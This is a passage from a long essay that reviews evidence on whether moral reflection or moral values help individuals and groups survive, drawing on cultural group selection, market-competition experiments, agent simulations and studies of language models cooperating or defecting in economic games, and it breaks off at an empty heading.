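Rules can also spread between groups through conquest, or because people imitate a successful neighbouring group or move into it. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and others call this cultural group selection. Migration erodes differences in norms between groups less than differences in genes, because newcomers can learn the local rules. Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated in 2009 that neighbouring nations differ more than ten times as much in culture as in genes. The process may still be slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson used records of societies in New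 Guinea to estimate in 1995 that a single beneficial custom would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way.

Cultural group selection doesn't require anyone to reflect. A group that arrived at a good food-sharing rule through superstition would do as well as one that reasoned its way there. Reflection gives a group an advantage only if it helps the group find good rules more often or replace bad ones sooner. This is plausible, but Kitcher's account doesn't measure it.

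Moral reflection might also weaken a group at war. Darwin included patriotism and obedience, as well as sympathy, among the virtues that help a tribe defeat others, and he thought disciplined soldiers won mainly because each trusted his comrades. Soldiers can rely less on a comrade who stops to ask whether an attack is just, even if he is right to ask.

### Deliberating about how much the group needs

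Lahti and Weinstein make the most direct claim that moral deliberation raises fitness. They argue that neither moral nor selfish behaviour is always advantageous, so evolution favoured a tendency to deliberate between them. People who deliberate can serve the group when it is in danger and themselves when it is safe.

In one illustration, several crews race for prize money. The first boat wins half the money, the second wins half of what remains, and so on. The rowers in each boat divide their winnings by seat in the same way. A rower can stop rowing to try to take a better seat from someone else. Moving up one seat doubles a rower's winnings, and so does moving up one place in the race. A rower at the back of the leading boat can gain only by fighting for a better seat, while the rower in the best seat of a trailing boat can gain only if the boat overtakes another.

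Moral deliberation, in Lahti and Weinstein's sense, is partly strategic because it tracks which choice will benefit the individual. It also needs support from other people. In the group of 100, a person who cooperates gains only 0.05 in fitness from her own cooperation and loses 1, however much danger the group is in. Lahti and Weinstein accept that serving the group is unlikely to be worthwhile for someone who does it alone. They think people serve it when others do the same and when shirkers lose their reputations.

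Deliberation of this kind can endanger the group. If everyone relaxes when times are good, members may compete to be slightly more selfish than their neighbours until the group can't withstand a sudden threat. Lahti and Weinstein suggest that people treat moral rules as absolute because this slows the decline. A group might therefore do best if its members didn't reconsider their rules too readily, even though each could gain by doing so. Leaders, who hold the best positions in the group, also have a motive to exaggerate outside threats, so a member who deliberates on bad information may give up too much. These are hypotheses, and Lahti and Weinstein note that researchers had yet to test whether people's moral decisions depend on how secure they think their group is.

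### How competition spreads conduct that owners dislike

In a market, a scrupulous firm often has to compete alone against rivals who will copy anything that lowers their costs. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition can spread conduct that people usually blame on greed. His examples are child labour, corruption, high executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities.

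Suppose a shirt sells for 10 and is made by adults at a cost of 8. A rival hires children, which lowers its cost to 6, and cuts its price to 7. A maker who refuses to hire children now loses 1 on every shirt she sells at that price. Even before the price falls that far, her income shrinks, and Shleifer assumes that people behave less ethically when they are poorer, just as they buy less of most goods. She may start hiring children even though she still thinks it is wrong.

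Corruption spreads in the same way if it lowers costs. An importer who bribes an official to reduce his tariff can undercut honest importers, and neither he nor the official has a reason to report the other. If the importer has to pay a bribe for a permit he is already entitled to, his costs rise, so he has a reason to complain. But this kind of corruption can still spread through competition for government posts. Where senior officials auction the posts, honest candidates can't afford them, because they wouldn't collect the bribes that pay for the job.

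Firms that earn more than they need to survive can afford to act ethically. Shleifer thinks protests can persuade Nike, which profits from its brand, to stop using child labour, but won't persuade subcontractors with no profits to spare. He also thinks ethical firms can't just wait for customers to start valuing their conduct, because many would fail first. He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct and tend to adopt more inclusive values. He relies on examples and economic reasoning, and the firm owners he describes have moral preferences but don't reflect on them.

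### Experiments with mice and leprosy patients

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment that seemed to show markets directly changing people's morals. Participants chose between saving a laboratory mouse and taking money to let it die. The mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 46% of the 124 people who decided alone accepted the mouse's death for €10 or less. The share was 72% among sellers who each bargained with one buyer over how to split €20, and 76% among sellers in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers.

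In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) noticed that the people who decided alone had made one decision, whereas the traders had bargained for ten rounds. They ran a similar experiment in which taking the money prevented a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. The table shows the share of participants willing to take 10 francs or less.

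| | Deciding alone | Bargaining in a market |
|---|---|---|
| **One round** | 41.2% | 41.8% |
| **Ten rounds** | 69.4% | 74.5% |

Neither difference between deciding alone and bargaining is significant, so repetition explains the original gap. Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams used the lowest price that each person accepted in any round, which gave someone who wavered ten chances to appear selfish. With each person's median price instead, the figures for ten rounds are 57.1% and 56.6%, still higher than for one round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat a generous choice in one round as permission for a selfish one in another. They don't claim that markets never affect morals.

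### Forty-five experiments on one question

Results depend heavily on experimental design, so Huber, Dreber and colleagues had many research teams test the question independently for *Competition and moral behavior* (2023). Teams submitted 95 designs, each with a competitive condition and a control condition. The organizers chose 50 at random, and 45 teams delivered working experiments. In January 2022, 18,123 people took part online, about 400 per design.

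In one design, participants earned £0.10 for each puzzle they said they had solved. In the competitive condition, they also earned £0.70 if they reported solving more puzzles than another participant. In another design, people competed for a £10 prize by positioning sliders on a screen, and then decided how much of £0.50 to give to charity.

Competition slightly reduced moral behaviour, by 0.086 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.144). If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a random participant from the competitive condition would behave more morally than one from the control condition about 47.6% of the time, compared with 50% if competition had no effect. When Huber and colleagues used each team's own planned analysis, the estimated reduction was almost the same (0.085), but it narrowly missed their strict threshold for significance.

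Results varied across the designs more than chance would explain. Four found clear evidence that competition made behaviour less moral, and one found clear evidence that it made behaviour more moral. Huber and colleagues calculate that a design picked at random could be expected to give a result between −0.48 and 0.31. The half of the designs that other teams had rated higher showed no reliable effect on its own. In four designs, noticeably more people dropped out of one condition than the other, and without these designs the average effect shrinks to about −0.066.

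Losing may make people more dishonest than competing itself does. Members of one of the 45 teams wrote in The Conversation that only the losers of their number-guessing game became more dishonest afterwards, by 0.34 standard deviations. This came from an exploratory analysis that nobody had yet replicated. If it holds up, a scrupulous trader who loses customers to competitors might become less scrupulous.

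Competition can also affect moral judgment. Chen (2016), in *Markets, Morality, and Economic Growth*, randomly assigned data-entry workers to be paid either by rank or by the amount they completed, then asked whether they would push one person in front of a trolley to save five. Competition made workers more likely to refuse, but in rich countries it made them less likely to. Chen suggests that competition that seems unfair or unfamiliar arouses negative emotions, which lead people to reject the killing.

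These experiments compare average conduct with and without competition, but they don't measure whether scrupulous people lose. In the puzzle design, someone who solves ten puzzles and reports ten earns £1. If her opponent also solves ten but claims twelve, he earns £1.90. Honesty loses here because of the payment rules, and no partner can later refuse to deal with the cheat. Nobody in the experiments can go out of business, whereas the average conduct of real firms could worsen either because owners lower their standards or because owners with high standards close down. The experiments also don't separate participants who reflected on what was right from those who acted out of habit.

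### Whether scrupulous firms survive

Competition doesn't have to lower standards at all, according to the model in Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*. Each supplier chooses a price and an ethical standard a. Let c(a) be the cost of making one unit, φ(a) the amount by which the standard reduces what customers will pay (negative if they value it), W(a) the good that the standard does per unit sold, and α the weight that the supplier gives to this good. If the supplier can set its price freely, it chooses the standard at which

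c′(a) + φ′(a) = αW′(a).

The firm raises its standard until the next improvement would reduce its profit on each unit by as much as it thinks the improvement is worth. In the model, the number of rivals doesn't affect this choice. With more rivals, cutting corners attracts more customers, but each customer brings in less profit, and the two effects cancel exactly.

These effects no longer cancel if the price is fixed. A doctor whose fees the government sets can't attract patients by charging less, but he can attract some by signing false sick notes. More competition then lowers standards, though it raises them if customers prefer ethical suppliers.

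The result also depends on how suppliers think about morality. The equation describes a supplier who cares about consequences, to whom harm from two units matters twice as much as harm from one. Another supplier might care about following a principle, and care equally however many units she sells. She has to give up more profit to follow it as her sales grow, so competition that increases each firm's sales weakens her standards, while competition from new firms that take some of her customers strengthens them. Neither kind of competition changes the standards of a supplier who follows Kant's principle and chooses as if every supplier would make the same choice.

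Even when prices are flexible, intense competition can push the most ethical suppliers into losses. At a price of 9, the shirt maker can keep using only adult labour by giving up part of her profit, but at 7 she can't do so for long unless enough customers will pay more for shirts made by adults. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, profit-making firms with different ethical preferences then converge on the standard of the least ethical firm. Not-for-profit organizations have to do the same unless something protects them from competition.

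*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) disputes the more reassuring part of this result. It argues that markets transmit moral values imperfectly, so suppliers do too little good even when some are highly ethical, and that competition helps less ethical suppliers drive out the highly ethical ones.

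## Simulated societies of moral and selfish agents

When researchers compare real firms, they have trouble separating the effects of an owner's morals from those of her costs, customers and luck. In a simulation, they can give agents different values, put them in the same world and see which kinds are left at the end. Some researchers have used programs with fixed rules, and others have used programs that learn by trial and error. The most recent agents are language models that write out their reasoning before they act.

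### Programs that can read each other

The philosopher Peter Danielson, in *Artificial Morality* (1992), turned Gauthier's constrained maximizer and its rivals into computer programs. Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, explains that these programs played a single prisoner's dilemma and could recognize each other's strategies before they moved. The main kinds were unconditional cooperators, straightforward maximizers, Gauthier's constrained maximizer (here called the conditional cooperator), and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with agents that would defect if it defected.

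In the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, the agent in the row earns the following, with the average for a population that contains equal numbers of each kind:

| | Unconditional | Straightforward | Conditional | Reciprocal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional** | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| **Straightforward** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Conditional** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.25 |
| **Reciprocal** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

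The reciprocal cooperator earns more than Gauthier's type only because it cheats unconditional cooperators, who would never have cheated it. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, the two types earn the same.

Exploiting unconditional cooperators also protects the population. Among conditional cooperators, unconditional ones earn 3 like everyone else, so their share can drift upwards by chance. If it passes three quarters, a straightforward maximizer earns more than 3 and starts to spread. Reciprocal cooperators prevent this by driving out the unconditional ones. Gauthier replied that a reciprocal cooperator is a "moral monster". Philipps compares it to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes, and he thinks the argument becomes repugnant once one imagines real people in place of the rabbits.

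How well reciprocal cooperators do also depends on what happens when two of them meet. Each will cooperate only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, so each waits for the other to commit. Philipps suggests that two players with the same rule should cooperate by default whenever the rule leaves them stuck, and Danielson had proposed a narrower version of this default. The table assumes that two reciprocal cooperators cooperate. If they defect instead, they average only 1.75 in the mixed population, and Gauthier's type wins.

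Philipps describes the programs by their level of reflection. An agent that doesn't reflect has two possible rules, to cooperate or to defect. One that responds to its partner's expected action has four, and one that responds to its partner's rule, as the reciprocal cooperator does, has sixteen. The next level has 65,536. This reflection is strategic, since the reciprocal cooperator looks at its partner's rule only to find out whether it can get away with cheating. Philipps doubts that moral and rational choices can coincide permanently, because an agent can always move up another level, where they may differ again.

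Looking for people to exploit also takes time. Philipps illustrates this with two merchants, a conditional cooperator who sells to everyone at a fair price and a reciprocal cooperator who gives the fair price only to customers who bargain for it. Max Weber thought that department stores with fixed prices had strongly promoted capitalism in the United States, because customers could trust the price and no longer had to haggle. He thought the practice had religious and moral origins.

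Moral agents do less well in the game of Chicken, which Danielson also studied. In this game, two farmers behind a dike each hope that the other will reinforce it before a storm, and both are ruined if neither does. The successful strategy is to work when the neighbour clearly won't and stay at home when he will. Philipps calls someone who does this a bully.

### Learning from moral rewards

Danielson's programs keep the same strategy throughout. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) discusses agents that develop their strategies by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and gradually favoring those that bring more reward. A designer can build in a moral principle by giving the agent an extra, "intrinsic" reward for following it. The agent then learns which actions satisfy the principle.

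In 2023, Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi tested such rewards on pairs of learners playing repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. A selfish learner's reward was its own payoff. Among the moral learners, a utilitarian's reward was the sum of both payoffs. Another received a bonus each time it acted kindly, a third got more reward the more equal the two payoffs were, and a fourth lost reward whenever it defected on a partner who had just cooperated.

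These rewards lead to different behaviour in the donation game. The utilitarian learns to cooperate with everyone, so a selfish partner learns to defect on it. More experience won't correct this, because the utilitarian values the pair's total payoff, which is 3 while it cooperates and would be 0 if it stopped. The learner that values equality cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors, so nobody exploits it for long. The learner that avoids betraying cooperators has no reason to prefer either action when its partner keeps defecting.

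In 2024, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi put learners with different moral rewards into one population and let them choose their partners. Some kinds of moral learner led selfish ones to cooperate more. The learners changed their behaviour but didn't reproduce, so these experiments measure how much each type earns, not whether it would spread. The learners also acquire habits that satisfy a principle someone else chose, which isn't moral reflection.

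### Agents that infer motives

Max Kleiman-Weiner, Alejandro Vientós, David Rand and Joshua Tenenbaum (2025) designed an agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, that infers its partner's motives from the partner's actions. It cares about its own payoff, and about its partner's only to the extent that it believes the partner cares in the same way.

Suppose an agent values its partner's payoff in proportion to the probability p that the partner is like itself. In the donation game, it then gains 4p − 1 in satisfaction from cooperating, so it cooperates when p is above 1/4. Suppose also that reciprocators and selfish agents are equally common, and that reciprocators cooperate 95% of the time while selfish agents cooperate 5% of the time, by mistake. If a stranger defects on its first move, p falls from 50% to 5% and the agent stops cooperating. But if the stranger has already cooperated three times,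 one defection leaves p above 99%, so the agent treats it as a mistake and keeps cooperating. Tit-for-tat would retaliate in both cases.

In evolutionary competition, the Bayesian Reciprocator beat fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, and it sustained cooperation in a wider range of games and at higher error rates. It also did well when agents met only once but could observe how others had behaved. It comes closer to moral reflection than Danielson's programs do because it gives weight to its partner's welfare. But it reasons mostly about whether the partner deserves that weight, and it does not examine whether its own values are right. If inferring motives took as much time as deliberation does in the foraging models, the agent would lose some of its advantage.

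### A hunter-gatherer society of language models

*An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which agents are born with inherited values, reason in words, and die. The appendix of its 2025 preprint, *Why Are We Moral?*, contains the agents' instructions and accounts of several agents' lives.

The agents live in a text-based world of plants, prey and other agents. Each has up to 40 health points (HP), which it loses over time and regains by eating. It can gather plants, hunt, send messages, give HP away, rob, fight or have a child. A child costs its parent 10 HP and starts life with about 3, so it will probably die unless someone feeds it. Every run begins with eight agents aged 10, two of each moral type:

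- Selfish agents want a long life and many children, but help nobody, including their children.
- Kin-focused agents care for their relatives and may do anything to outsiders.
- Reciprocal agents help those who would help them in return.
- Universal agents care about everyone and never rob or fight.

Children inherit their parent's type without mutation, and agents can't copy a more successful neighbour's values. Agents age one year per step and can't live beyond 20, so the founders are dead after about 10 of the 80 steps. A type needs at least four generations of descendants to survive to the end.

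The simulation compares moral values with selfish ones, but doesn't compare agents that reflect with agents that don't. At each step, a language model (GPT-5-mini) reads what has happened to the agent and writes up to 500 words of reasoning before it chooses an action. In a second round, it checks whether its facts are right and whether its plans fit its moral type. A universal agent does something very like moral reflection when it considers who needs food and whether its plan fits its principles, but a selfish agent reasons just as long and checks itself just as carefully. Thinking also uses no HP or game time.

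Zhou and colleagues removed the checking round in one test, but only to see how it affected behaviour. Another model, GPT-5, guessed each agent's type from its actions, with an accuracy of 0.89 for the full design and 0.84 without the checking round. Accuracy fell to 0.78 without long-term memory and to 0.67 without any of the special modules. Zhou and colleagues report no survival counts for agents without the checking round, so the round might have helped agents survive, hurt them or made no difference. A kin-focused agent that forgot its principles might share more with outsiders and gain allies, or it might neglect a child.

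### Who survived

In the baseline setting, food was plentiful, agents could see each other's types, and they had two rounds of messages and gifts before each round of hunting and gathering. Each of the other settings changed one of these conditions, by making food scarce, allowing only one round of messages and gifts (which Zhou and colleagues call "high social cost"), or hiding the types. The table shows the number of runs in which each type had at least one living member at step 80.

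| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish | Nobody survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| **Scarce food** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **High social cost** | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Types hidden** | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation drives survival, that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable, and that selection works strongly against selfishness in every setting. The totals partly support these conclusions. Universal agents survived in 12 of the 20 runs and selfish ones in 4, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. Universal agents also survived in at least half the runs in every setting.

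Reciprocal agents were less stable. In the baseline they survived in only 2 of 8 runs, as often as selfish agents, so this result counts against reciprocity as much as against selfishness.

Kin-focused agents performed best in the baseline. According to Zhou and colleagues, they accepted help from universal agents early on, did less than their share for the group, and spent what they saved on their families. Near the end of their lives, they gave their remaining HP to their descendants. Once a family was large enough, it could live on cooperation among its members.

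These agents failed completely when food was scarce or communication was limited. In a run with high social cost, one of them had 15 HP at step 10 and used 10 to have a child, which was born with 2. At the next step it gave the child 2 more, leaving itself with 3. No other agent attacked either of them, but the parent couldn't find enough plants to recover and starved by step 16, and the child died soon afterwards.

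Zhou and colleagues count a type as a survivor if it has even one member left. This is a crude measure of fitness, since a type with one member scores the same as a type with ten. They say they stopped at 80 steps because usually no more than one type was left by then. But the counts add up to 34 surviving types in 20 runs, so in many runs the competition was still undecided.

Most of the differences between settings could also be due to chance. Universal agents survived in 4 of 8 baseline runs and in 4 of 4 runs with hidden types. If hiding types made no difference, a result at least this favourable to universal agents would occur about 14% of the time. The drop in kin-focused agents' survival, from 6 of 8 baseline runs to 0 of 4 in two other settings, is better supported. In each of those settings, a drop this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting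 a real difference between survival rates of 50% and 75%, researchers would need about 58 runs in each setting. These would cost about $2,200 per setting, based on Zhou and colleagues' estimate of roughly $38 a run.

Kin-focused agents again survived most often when the baseline was repeated with two other language models, in 7 of 8 runs with Qwen-3.5 and 5 of 8 with Kimi-K2.5. They also led, in 2 of 4 runs, when the simulation started with 16 agents. Their success in a rich environment is therefore the most thoroughly checked result, while the advantage of reciprocal and universal agents in harder conditions rests on a few runs with one model.

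### The cost of moral judgment

Zhou and colleagues explain the differences between settings by what they call the cost of moral judgment. An agent that helps selectively must spend part of its short life deciding whom to trust, and it may exclude a potential ally by mistake or be excluded itself. A universal agent avoids most of this because it helps first, whoever the other agent is. It also never does anything that others could take for hostility, so it soon gains a good reputation. This cost of judging others differs from the cost of examining one's own conduct.

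An agent that judges strangers before helping them could plausibly lose more by turning away honest ones than it gains by avoiding cheats. In the donation game with b = 4 and c = 1, a partnership of five rounds is worth 15, while trying to cooperate with a cheat once loses 1. Suppose half of all strangers are cheats. An agent that helps everyone once, then stops helping those who don't help back, earns an average of 7 per stranger. An agent that judges every stranger correctly before helping earns 7.5. If it still recognized every cheat but turned away more than one in fifteen honest strangers, it would earn less than the agent that didn't judge.

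The instructions for universal agents allow this behavior. Zhou and colleagues describe these agents' cooperation as unconditional, but the prompt lets them stop working with anyone who exploits them, as long as they don't retaliate. This gives them some protection that the unconditional cooperators in Danielson's tournament lacked.

The survival counts are weaker evidence for the explanation than Zhou and colleagues suggest. In the preprint, they write that universal agents "lead precisely when judgment becomes costly", and cite the runs with hidden types and those with high social cost. Universal agents did lead when types were hidden, surviving in 4 of 4 runs, while reciprocal agents survived in 2. But under high social cost, reciprocal agents survived in 3 of 4 runs and universal agents in 2. No agents of any type survived in the fourth run.

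High social cost is also a poor test of the idea. Agents had less time to negotiate, but they could still see each other's types, so they didn't have to work out whom to trust. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reciprocal agents' success to their ability to identify good partners immediately. Survival was also identical to that with scarce food, where judging others was easy and agents had the usual two rounds. If the difficulty of judgment determined the winner, we would expect survival to differ between the two settings.

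Only the four runs with hidden types test the explanation directly, and they don't isolate it. Zhou and colleagues describe reciprocal agents that mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones, but they don't report how often this happened or how much HP the reciprocal agents lost as a result. One could measure the effect by giving agents type labels that were wrong 10%, 20% or 30% of the time and recording how reciprocal agents' survival changed.

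Selfish agents died out in all four runs with hidden types. They lasted about 30 steps longer than when types were visible, because they could join in with the others and have children before anyone noticed that they never shared. After that, other agents stopped hunting with them.

### Selfish agents that attack each other

When food was scarce, Zhou and colleagues also saw what they call self-purging, in which selfish agents attack each other, without being told to, because each sees the other as its most dangerous competitor. The paper describes such killing as rare and follows one case in detail.

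At step 1 of that run, before either selfish agent had harmed anyone, a reciprocal agent read their labels and proposed that the others eliminate them. At step 2, one selfish agent attacked the other, reasoning that an agent of its own type would compete for the same opportunities. It attacked again at steps 4 to 9. The victim never hit back and kept trying to arrange hunts with the other agents, who ignored it. At step 10, a kin-focused agent killed the weakened victim. At step 15, the kin-focused agent and the reciprocal agent killed the attacker. Neither selfish agent had left any children.

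In the case that Zhou and colleagues describe most fully, one selfish agent weakened the other, and a coalition killed both. The coalition mattered at least as much as the quarrel, and an agent that was meant to have moral values started it. Reciprocal agents may care only about those who care about them, but planning to kill two neighbours because of a label is hard to call an advantage of morality.

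The attacker also served its own interests poorly. Under the rules given to agents, an attacker loses 1 HP in a fight and gains no food. A robber also loses 1 HP, but against an equally strong agent it succeeds 60% of the time and takes 3 HP, for an average net gain of 0.8 HP. A shrewder selfish agent might have robbed its rival, or joined forces with it against the coalition that wanted them both dead. Better strategic deliberation could have made selfishness more successful.

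### What the prompts decide

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the agents follow their prompts. They regard as emergent only the results for the population, such as which type survives. But the prompts make the types differ in more than their attitudes to other people.

The most important difference is that selfish agents neglect their children. Zhou and colleagues designed them this way because a selfish agent that cared for its children would be hard to tell apart from a kin-focused one. But children start with so little HP that neglect alone could make a type fail, even if everyone treated it kindly. An agent that exploited strangers and fed its children would be much closer to the selfish competitor in most evolutionary models. That agent counts as moral in this simulation, where it is called kin-focused, and it won most often in the baseline.

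The prompts also describe reciprocal agents as fair, trustworthy and wise, universal agents as compassionate, brave and wise, and selfish agents as willing to lie, steal and manipulate. A language model might plan more carefully when it plays someone wise than when it plays a thief. If so, survival would partly reflect how well the model played each part. Zhou and colleagues reworded the prompts in two ways and found that agents remained about as recognizable, but they kept the meaning the same and don't report survival. A better test would give all four types the same description except for whose welfare they value.

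The agents' instructions may have encouraged cooperation too. According to them, a prey animal has about 13 HP, and killing it reliably takes about four hunters. But the preprint's table of settings gives prey about 5 HP, and a successful blow does 6 damage. If the table is right, a lone hunter would land such a blow about 75% of the time and usually kill the animal, so agents needed each other less than the instructions implied.

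A separate test, in which agents chose whom to invite on a joint venture, shows their preferences for partners more clearly. Zhou and colleagues made 144 pairings from the four moral types and three levels of strength, and ran each pairing ten times. Universal agents invited everyone. The others preferred reciprocal and universal partners to kin-focused and selfish ones, so moral values did attract invitations. But kin-focused agents invited universal agents less often than they invited reciprocal agents, and some explained that universal agents might spread their time over too many projects.

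No agent in these runs could change its values. The checking round tests only whether a plan fits the agent's moral type, not whether the type is worth keeping. A universal agent can't conclude that its first duty is to its starving child, and a selfish one can't decide after a lonely life to start sharing. The simulation therefore leaves out reflective endorsement and the possibility that reflection changes an agent's type. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating their results as a source of hypotheses. One hypothesis that would be easy to test on their platform is that universal agents survive more often with the checking round than without it.

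## Language models that reason before they choose

Every agent in the hunter-gatherer simulation reasoned before it acted, so the simulation doesn't compare agents that reason with agents that don't. Researchers can test the effect of reasoning by having language models play the same game with and without a reasoning step. Many compare ordinary models with reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in many written steps before answering. Unless the experimenter raises a moral question, these steps are mostly about how many points each choice would earn, so most of this evidence is about strategic deliberation.

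### Giving less after thinking

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested language models with a one-off public goods game like the one Rand and his collaborators had given to people. Each of the four players has 100 points and contributes all or none of them.

OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When it had to list its reasoning first, its contribution rate fell by about 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen. In one trial, the last of five steps was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the instructions gave the model no goal.

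Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models, each pair from one company. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated, first without reasoning and then with it.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, then o1** | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, then its Thinking version** | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3, then R1** | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
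| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then with extended thinking** | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

This prisoner's dilemma is a donation game in which giving up 100 points gives the partner 200. At the rates in the table, two GPT-4os would end up with 195 points each on average, and two o1s with 116. If one of each met, o1 would average 274 and GPT-4o 37. So o1 does better than GPT-4o against either partner, but every o1 in a pair lowers the pair's total by 79. (o1 also took about 26 seconds to answer and GPT-4o less than two, which made no difference to the points.)

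Claude changed least, and its pair is the only one of the four that compares the same model with reasoning on and off. The other three pairs each compare two separate models, whose training may differ in other ways.

In a further experiment, GPT-4o and o1 played the public goods game for ten rounds in groups of four, with 100 runs for each possible mixture of the two models. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, close to the 4,000 that full cooperation would add. Groups of only o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less and the game's rules give all four players the same share of the pot.

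Still, o1 may not have earned more than a GPT-4o would have in its place. Four GPT-4os that each contribute 95% of the time average 195 points each per round. An o1 that contributes 20% of the time matches this only if the other three contribute at least 70% of the time. Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o contributed less and less when it played with o1, and in evenly mixed groups, cooperation settled below 50%.

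### Groups of identical models

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven copies of the same model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. A model's average earnings were therefore also its group's average, and no model could earn more by exploiting a different model.

In each round, agents could contribute up to 20 tokens to a pool, which grew by 60% and was split equally among its members. They could also join an institution whose members could reward or punish one another. Either action cost 1 token. A reward added 1 token to the receiver's total, and a punishment removed 3. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything, and 40 if nobody contributed anything.

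Each token contributed adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, each punishment removes 4, and rewards move tokens between players without changing the total. The third column below shows what each model would have earned if nobody had punished, calculated from these amounts.

| | Contribution | Actual payoff | Payoff without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 18.7 | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 14.9 | 41.4 | 48.9 |
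| **DeepSeek-V3** | 14.3 | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| **GPT-4o** | 13.7 | 48.1 | 48.2 |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | 12.6 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | 11.1 | 41.5 | 46.6 |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | 9.3 | 43.7 | 45.6 |
| **o1-preview** | 9.2 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| **o1-mini** | 5.4 | 39.8 | 43.2 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than all the reasoning models. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned harder, which is the opposite of what the title of the paper suggests. It also earned less, because it punished more. At high effort its agents ended up with less than if nobody had contributed at all, though this comes from a single run, as does the result for o1-preview. (The other models had five runs each.)

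The ordinary models also did some reasoning, since every agent had to justify its decision in words. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort these justifications and found that agents in increasingly cooperative groups used cooperative arguments 63 percentage points more often than agents in groups where cooperation collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often mentioned Nash equilibrium and free-riding. The cooperative arguments weren't purely moral. In one example, Llama gave its full 20 tokens to raise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff".

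### Games with a moral story

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in repeated two-player games. Some versions described the game neutrally, while others gave the models a reason to think about right and wrong by setting it in a story about keeping a contract, protecting users' privacy or avoiding pollution. In the main experiments, the opponent either always cooperated or always defected. The two games, four descriptions, two opponents, and presence or absence of a risk of elimination made 32 versions, and each model played each version five times.

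The table gives averages for four of the models. The payoff ranges from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model always chose the option that earned it the most, given what its opponent did.

| | Cooperation, neutral | Cooperation, moral story | Payoff, neutral | Payoff, moral story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 20.1 | 68.1 | 79.8 | 32.3 |
| **o3-mini (reasoning)** | 20.1 | 46.9 | 80.0 | 53.0 |
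| **DeepSeek-V3** | 5.6 | 22.7 | 93.6 | 76.1 |
| **DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning)** | 0.7 | 15.3 | 99.5 | 83.5 |

All nine models, including the reasoning models, cooperated more when the game had a moral story. R1 cooperated less than V3, a non-reasoning model, as in Li and Shirado's experiments. But the reasoning model o3-mini cooperated about twice as often as V3.

The fall in payoffs is less informative. Cooperation and payoff add up to about 100 in every case because the score compares each choice only with the alternative in the same round. An opponent that always does the same thing can't reward a cooperative player later, so these games leave out most of the ways moral restraint could benefit a player.

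The privacy story shows how the pair's joint earnings, which Backmann and colleagues didn't measure, can differ from a player's own. Two companies decide whether to train their models on data that violates users' privacy. Suppose 100 people would normally sign up each month. If both companies respect privacy, they get 50 users each. If only one does, it gets 25 and its rival gets 75. If neither does, a scandal leaves them with 30 each. When its rival respects privacy, a company loses 25 users by doing the same, and the total doesn't change. When its rival doesn't, the company loses only 5 users by respecting privacy and the total rises from 60 to 100, but all of the increase goes to the rival.

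Neither total includes the harm to users. Most models cooperated least often in the privacy story and most often in the contract story, where the only victim would be a business partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the models treat partners better than competitors. If so, a moral story mainly encourages loyalty to the other player, which would hurt everyone else in a case like price fixing.

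### What if everybody did that?

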